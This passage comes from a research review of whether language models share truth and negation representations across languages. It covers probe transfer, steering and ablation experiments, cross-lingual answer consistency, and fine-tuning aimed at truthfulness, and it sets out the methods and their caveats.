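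On the hub account, the best source language depends on the training data. Alibaba trained Qwen on a lot of Chinese, and Qwen2.5-14B's best results for Thai and Malay came from mapping their hidden states into the Chinese space. But Khmer did best with a Malay probe and Lao with a Thai one, which suggests that related or neighbouring languages can matter more than a single hub. These were the highest scores among many combinations.

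The dissenting studies lead to different predictions. If knowledge depends on the language of the question, probes should transfer worse for local facts than for the capitals and chemical symbols that fill translated test sets. If hidden states carry a strong language offset at every layer, a transferred probe could rank statements well but use the wrong threshold, as Kyriakou and colleagues' French probe did on Spanish answers. In Xiao and colleagues' study, however, correcting the average made little difference at the best layers.

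Training probes on the same true and false statements in Llama-2 and Baichuan-2 would better distinguish the main accounts. If English is special in itself, probes trained on English should transfer best to other languages in both models. If the hub account is right, English probes should transfer best in Llama-2 and Chinese probes in Baichuan-2. If the space is neutral, no language's probes should consistently transfer best once the probes are equally accurate in their own languages.

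## Does the model use a shared representation when it answers?

Models use some directions that several languages share, most clearly for negation. It is still uncertain whether they use a shared truth direction to judge statements, because none of the studies below took a truth direction from one language and tested whether it changes the model's judgments in another. The closest experiments change something other than truth, use artificial languages, or intervene only on English statements.

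### Why a successful probe isn't enough

A probe finds a direction along which hidden states differ, but the model's later layers may ignore that direction. Let s be the score that decides the verdict, and let ∇s be its gradient, the direction in which a small change to the hidden state raises the score fastest. A small push of size α along a direction d of length 1 changes the score by about

α (∇s · d)

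A small push along the probe's direction will have almost no effect if that direction is at right angles to the gradient, even if the probe classifies every statement correctly. This can happen because the probe's direction depends on where true and false statements lie, while the gradient depends on what the later layers do with the hidden state.

Output language is a useful example because probes can identify a text's language in nearly every layer. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) used 20,000 pairs of sentences to find a direction that separates English from Chinese in each of the 24 layers of Qwen3.5-2B. Without intervention, 89% of the characters in the model's replies to Chinese prompts were Chinese. Removing the direction in an early or middle layer didn't change this, but removing it in the last layer reduced the share to 18%. A layer can therefore contain a clear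 language signal that the output doesn't depend on, although later layers might have rebuilt the signal after its removal.

Srivastav also added the direction while the model replied to English prompts. At layer 18, a strong push towards Chinese made 99.4% of the characters Chinese, compared with 2.7% for random pushes of the same size. But in the late layers of Llama-3.2-1B, random pushes also changed the output language somewhat, so researchers need this control in every layer they test.

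### The direct test for truth

The direct test is to compute a difference-of-means truth direction from English statements, then add it to the hidden states while the model judges false Arabic statements and subtract it while the model judges true ones. If the model uses this direction in Arabic, adding it should move the verdicts towards "true" and subtracting it should move them towards "false".

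Removing the direction tests whether the verdict depends on it:

h′ = h − (d · (h − μ)) d

Here d is the English truth direction scaled to length 1, and μ is the average Arabic hidden state. Every Arabic statement then has the same position along d, so d no longer separates true statements from false ones. Using the English average for μ would also shift all the Arabic states by a constant amount, and that shift alone could change the verdicts.

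Random directions are an easy control to beat because they are almost at right angles to the gradient. In 4,096 dimensions, a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.1 to the gradient has about six times the effect of a typical random one. Directions for sentiment or for likely text are stricter controls. In Marks and Tegmark's English experiments, the direction for likely text also changed many verdicts. The Arabic truth direction would show how large an effect to expect if the languages shared the direction completely.

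A push could also change the verdict just by making the word "yes" more likely. Asking both "Is this statement true?" and "Is this statement false?" would reveal this. A push that changes the model's judgement of the statement should raise the probability of "yes" for one question and "no" for the other, while a push that only promotes "yes" will raise its probability for both.

The rotations in RoSh changed verdicts in several languages, but they moved the whole hidden state, so they don't isolate a truth direction. Wu and colleagues' English sentiment direction also worked in Spanish and Chinese, but this doesn't show that a truth direction would transfer. *Cross-lingual Representation Learning via Centroid Intervention Fusion* (2026) notes that the steering studies it reviews did not explicitly examine whether interventions learned in different languages share a transferable structure.

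### An English direction for "not"

The most direct evidence that models use a shared direction concerns negation. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) studied six open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 12 billion parameters. They had GPT-5.4-mini write pairs of sentences in English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese that differ only in whether the verb is negated, such as "We will finish the chapter tonight" and "We will not finish the chapter tonight". For each language, they averaged the difference between the negated and affirmative hidden states over 150 pairs.

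They then added or subtracted this direction at one layer while the model translated other sentences. They did this at every token of the source sentence, but not in the instruction or the translation. A change counted as a success only if the translation had the opposite polarity, was in the right language, avoided repetition and kept the rest of the meaning. Human judges agreed with these automatic decisions on 96.5% of a large sample.

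Across the six models and four languages, the English direction added negation to between 48% and 100% of affirmative sentences and removed it from between 77% and 99% of negated ones. Random directions typically changed no sentences. Directions from the other languages also transferred, though less evenly. In Llama-3.1-8B, the French direction removed negation from only 43% of English sentences, 61% of Vietnamese ones and 49% of Chinese ones.

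In three of the models, Nguyen and colleagues also tested the English direction on Russian, Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian without adjusting it. The direction added negation to at least 85% of sentences and removed it from at least 88%. On longer, more natural sentences, success rates stayed high in Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, but for Vietnamese in Llama they fell to 58% for adding negation and 65% for removing it.

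The direction seems to represent more than the word "not". The models translated 44 negated Chinese examples with an opposite word or a negative prefix, as in "unwilling". Subtracting the direction reversed the meaning in 68% of these cases, for example by changing "unwilling" to "want".

Much smaller components can also control negation. Nguyen and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a hidden state as a sum of many learned features, only a few of which are active at once. In Gemma-3-4B, a single feature chosen using English data could add or remove negation in at least 91% of sentences in each of the four languages. It activates strongly on negation markers such as "not" and its equivalents in the other languages. The feature chosen in Llama worked less well in Vietnamese, where it was also active less often.

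Negation is still different from truth. "Paris is not in Vietnam" is negated and true, so a push that removes the negation makes the translation false. The push changes what the sentence claims rather than how the model judges that claim.

The formula of Bürger and colleagues, h ≈ μ + τ·g + τ·p·s, shows why this method may not find a truth direction. Negating a statement reverses both its truth value τ and its polarity p, so their product stays the same. Subtracting the affirmative version from the negated one therefore cancels the s term and leaves −2g when the affirmative version is true and +2g when it is false. These differences average to zero if half the affirmative sentences are true. Sentences about finishing a chapter tonight usually have no truth value that the model could determine, so they are unlikely to leave a consistent truth component either.

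### Does greater similarity mean a stronger effect?

The negation directions from different languages had cosine similarities between 0.48 and 0.82. For the Gemma models, Nguyen and colleagues calculated these after excluding a few dimensions whose extremely large values would have distorted the results.

A direction from one language can strongly affect another language even if the two languages' directions are only partly aligned. Suppose the English direction has a cosine similarity of c with the Vietnamese one, and later layers respond only to the component along the Vietnamese direction. A small English push then has c times the effect of an equal Vietnamese push. If c is 0.5, doubling the English push compensates. Nguyen and colleagues added two, four or six times the average difference between negated and affirmative sentences, so success rates near 100% don't require nearly identical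 directions. Because these pushes were strong, the results also don't show how much the model relies on the direction in ordinary translation.

In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) compared the similarity of steering vectors with their effect on a different behaviour, whether a model makes unsafe calls to software tools. They estimated a vector in each of five languages and tested each one in all five. The vectors generally transferred between languages. Transfer was best between Portuguese and Spanish, whose vectors were the most similar in every model (0.83 to 0.95), and weakest for English and Hindi, whose vectors were the least similar to the others.

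Similarity didn't predict which model would respond most. Ministral-3-8B had the highest average similarity, at 0.90, but the smallest effects. But Bonás and colleagues limited how hard they pushed each model so that it could still use tools normally, and Ministral's push was at most a quarter as strong as those for the other two small models, relative to each model's activations. The similarity between two vectors can indicate how much of an effect will carry over to another language, but the size of the effect also depends on how strong the push is and how sensitive the model is to it.

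Their controls also give a reason to test truth directions against shuffled labels. When they transferred vectors from a small Llama model to one with 70 billion parameters, a direction estimated from shuffled labels had a larger effect than the real direction in one setting.

### When languages share a subspace but not its meaning

Riemenschneider and Frank studied small models that do arithmetic in two artificial languages. They removed one language's answer representation and tested the other language. They also measured three kinds of similarity, which can give different results.

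Cross-readout tests whether an answer in one language is directly readable in the other. The researchers gave the model a sum in the first language and counted the readout as a success if the correct number scored highest among the second language's 113 number tokens. Matched-answer cosine compares the average hidden states for the same answer in the two languages, after subtracting each language's overall average. Subspace overlap compares the eight directions along which each language's answers vary most.

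For the removal test, Riemenschneider and Frank applied

x′ = x − BBᵀ(x − μ)

Here x is a hidden state in the tested language, μ is that language's average hidden state, and the columns of B are the other language's eight answer directions. In models trained only on addition, removing these directions reduced accuracy by 99 percentage points. Removing the corresponding subspace of a separately trained model reduced it by only 0.1 points, so the larger drop was not a general effect of removing eight directions.

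Despite this shared subspace, cross-readout was only 1.1% accurate in the addition models, close to the 0.9% expected from guessing. The models depended on the same directions across languages but used them for different numbers in each language.

The table compares models trained on different tasks, and each row averages 20 models. The last two columns give the accuracy of a probe trained in one language to detect whether the result of a calculation is 0 or 1, and tested in the other language. Guessing scores 50%.

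| Training tasks | Subspace overlap | Accuracy lost after removal | Cosine for zero | Average cosine for other numbers | Transfer, "result is 0" | Transfer, "result is 1" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.94 | 99 points | 0.05 | 0.02 | 50% | 50% |
| Subtraction | 0.89 | 99 points | 0.91 | −0.02 | 84% | 50% |
| Addition and subtraction | 0.86 | 94 points | 0.79 | 0.03 | 86% | 51% |
| Addition and finding the larger number | 0.92 | 98 points | 0.88 | 0.84 | 76% | 74% |

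The subtraction task aligns only zero. Because a − a = 0 for every number a, any relabelling that keeps all the subtractions correct must leave the answer zero in place, but it can still swap other numbers. The task of finding the larger number rules out those swaps as well. A second copy of the addition task, with its own label, produced almost no alignment, so extra training examples didn't help unless they ruled out other ways of matching the numbers.

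The architecture can also restrict the relabellings. When Riemenschneider and Frank made each language use the same vectors for numbers in questions and answers, training on addition alone was enough to align zero. Zero was then the most common cross-readout answer to problems whose correct answer was zero in 35 of 40 tests, compared with 1 of 40 in the original design.

These are one-layer models of a simple task, but they show a weakness of the removal test for truth. If Arabic used the English truth direction with its sign reversed, removing that direction would damage Arabic verdicts just as if the sign were the same. Adding the direction would distinguish the two cases, because if the sign were reversed, a push towards "true" in English would move Arabic verdicts towards "false".

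### Neurons that connect words for true and false

An ablation study of models' actual true-or-false verdicts is more directly about truth, but it covers only English. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) tested Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B on pairs of true and false statements that differed only in the fact they asserted. For each model, they kept only the pairs it judged correctly.

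Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu replaced the activations of one neuron in Llama, and two in each of the other models, with their values from the opposite statement. This removed 53% to 57% of the model's margin in favour of the correct verdict, so these core neurons carry a large part of the signal that produces a verdict in English.

Multiplying the vector a neuron adds to the residual stream by the output weights shows which words the neuron makes more or less likely. One of Gemma's core neurons promotes "nope" and the Chinese word for "no", and suppresses "yes" and "true". One of Qwen's promotes "right" and suppresses Chinese words for "wrong" and "error". The words that the core neurons in Llama and Mistral affect most are English.

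These pairings show that some neurons involved in English verdicts also affect related Chinese words. Showing that the neurons help classify Chinese statements as true or false would require repeating the intervention on Chinese text. The neurons might also help select the word for a verdict already computed in earlier layers.

The study's wider catalogue of neurons and other directions can't show how common such pairings are, because Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu selected its entries for words about truth or falsehood in any language. These words also don't reliably indicate what a direction does. In Qwen, one neuron promotes both "false" and a Chinese word for "false", yet it slightly pushed the model away from the correct verdict on both true and false statements.

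Many of these opposing directions act as counterweights. When the core signal weakens, their opposition weakens too, and eventually they may support the verdict. Within the range of naturally occurring activations, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu describe the contribution of a direction r as

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

where λ is 1 in the unmodified model, 0 when the core neurons no longer distinguish the two statements, and −1 when they have the values from the opposite statement. The part that doesn't depend on the core signal is own_r. A counterweight has a negative γ_r, so its contribution rises as λ falls. Of the 81 directions that the core neurons can influence, 52 were reliably counterweights and 16 reliably reinforced the core signal.

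Counterweights can make a removed direction look less important than it is. Suppose a core neuron adds 5 to the verdict margin and a counterweight subtracts 1, for a total of 4. Removing the core signal also removes the counterweight's opposition, so the margin falls by 4 instead of 5. Languages could differ in their counterweights even if they share the truth direction, so a truth-steering experiment should use several strengths, including some within the natural range.

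### Greater agreement need not mean greater truth

Some interventions try to make a model give the same answers in different languages, which is easier to measure than truth. In *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, Manev (2026) sampled repeated answers to factual questions and compared their distributions across languages using Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 if two distributions are identical and 1 if they share no answers. Across four open models, the average distance ranged from 0.13 between Spanish and Swedish to 0.28 between Bulgarian and Korean. Answers about capitals were much more consistent than answers about people's occupations or cities of origin.

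Manev then tried to make Gemma 3 12B answer English questions as it would answer them in German, Spanish or Bulgarian. He built steering vectors from pairs of answers, one preferred in English and one in the target language. Both answers could be correct, for example when the question was about the nationality of someone with two nationalities.

With one way of choosing the pairs, steering reduced the distance to the target language's answers from 0.58 to 0.50 for Bulgarian, from 0.52 to 0.44 for German and from 0.47 to 0.44 for Spanish. Telling the model to answer from the perspective of someone associated with the target language worked slightly better, giving distances of 0.49, 0.40 and 0.41. The model can therefore produce many of the target-language answers in English without new training.

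Steering also changed answers to ordinary questions that it was not meant to affect. In one setting, the Bulgarian vector worsened the results for 182 subjects and improved them for 36, while the Spanish vector worsened 234 and improved 58. These counts come from comparing distributions of answers and don't measure how many answers became false.

The same problem applies to true-or-false verdicts. Suppose a model judges the same 100 claims in English and in Arabic. It is right in both languages on 50 claims, only in English on 30, only in Arabic on 10, and in neither on 10.

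| Verdicts | Claims with the same verdict | Correct in English | Correct in Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 80 | 60 |
| Arabic copies English | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| English copies Arabic | 100 | 60 | 60 |

Both changes produce perfect agreement, but only copying English increases the number of correct verdicts. It still loses the 10 claims that the model judged correctly only in Arabic. This loss could be greater for the kind of local facts that Kang and Kim studied.

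Studies should therefore report accuracy alongside any measure of agreement. By that standard, latent-space intervention had little effect on KLAR. *Cross-lingual Representation Learning via Centroid Intervention Fusion* combines interventions for individual language pairs into one for all the languages, and reports consistent improvements over the separate interventions in four model families. This could mean that the languages share a structure, or that the combined intervention contains separate parts that each help different languages.

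### Training on selected languages

An earlier attempt to improve truthfulness across languages changed the model's weights instead of its hidden states. In *Selected Languages are All You Need for Cross-lingual Truthfulness Transfer*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured the distance between the hidden states of translated sentences at every layer, then grouped similar languages at the layer where this distance was smallest. From each group, they chose the language that did most to bring the others closer to English when they fine-tuned the model on it.

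They then trained models to translate English text into the selected languages, using passages from Wikipedia and a general translation dataset. They also included some ordinary English text to limit the loss of existing knowledge. They tested the models on TruthfulQA translated into nine languages, and the table shows averages across the nine.

| Model | Open answers, before | Open answers, after | Multiple choice, before | Multiple choice, after |
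|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 31.5% | 37.4% | 31.2% | 32.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 28.5% | 31.0% | 31.6% | 32.1% |
| Gemma-7B | 22.2% | 31.9% | 31.7% | 33.1% |

The score for open answers multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so it can rise without truthfulness increasing. For example, if half the answers are truthful and the informative share rises from 60% to 75%, the score rises from 30% to 37.5%. The multiple-choice scores don't include informativeness, and they improved by only 0.5 to 1.4 points.

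The averages also hide differences between languages. In LLaMA-3-8B, the score for open answers rose from 25.1% to 39.9% in Japanese but fell from 42.1% to 41.9% in Arabic. In Mistral-7B, the score fell by about a point in both Russian and Thai.

Liu and colleagues attribute the improvement to closer alignment between languages, but the models could also have learned useful facts from the Wikipedia passages. Training another copy on the same passages in English alone would help separate the two explanations.
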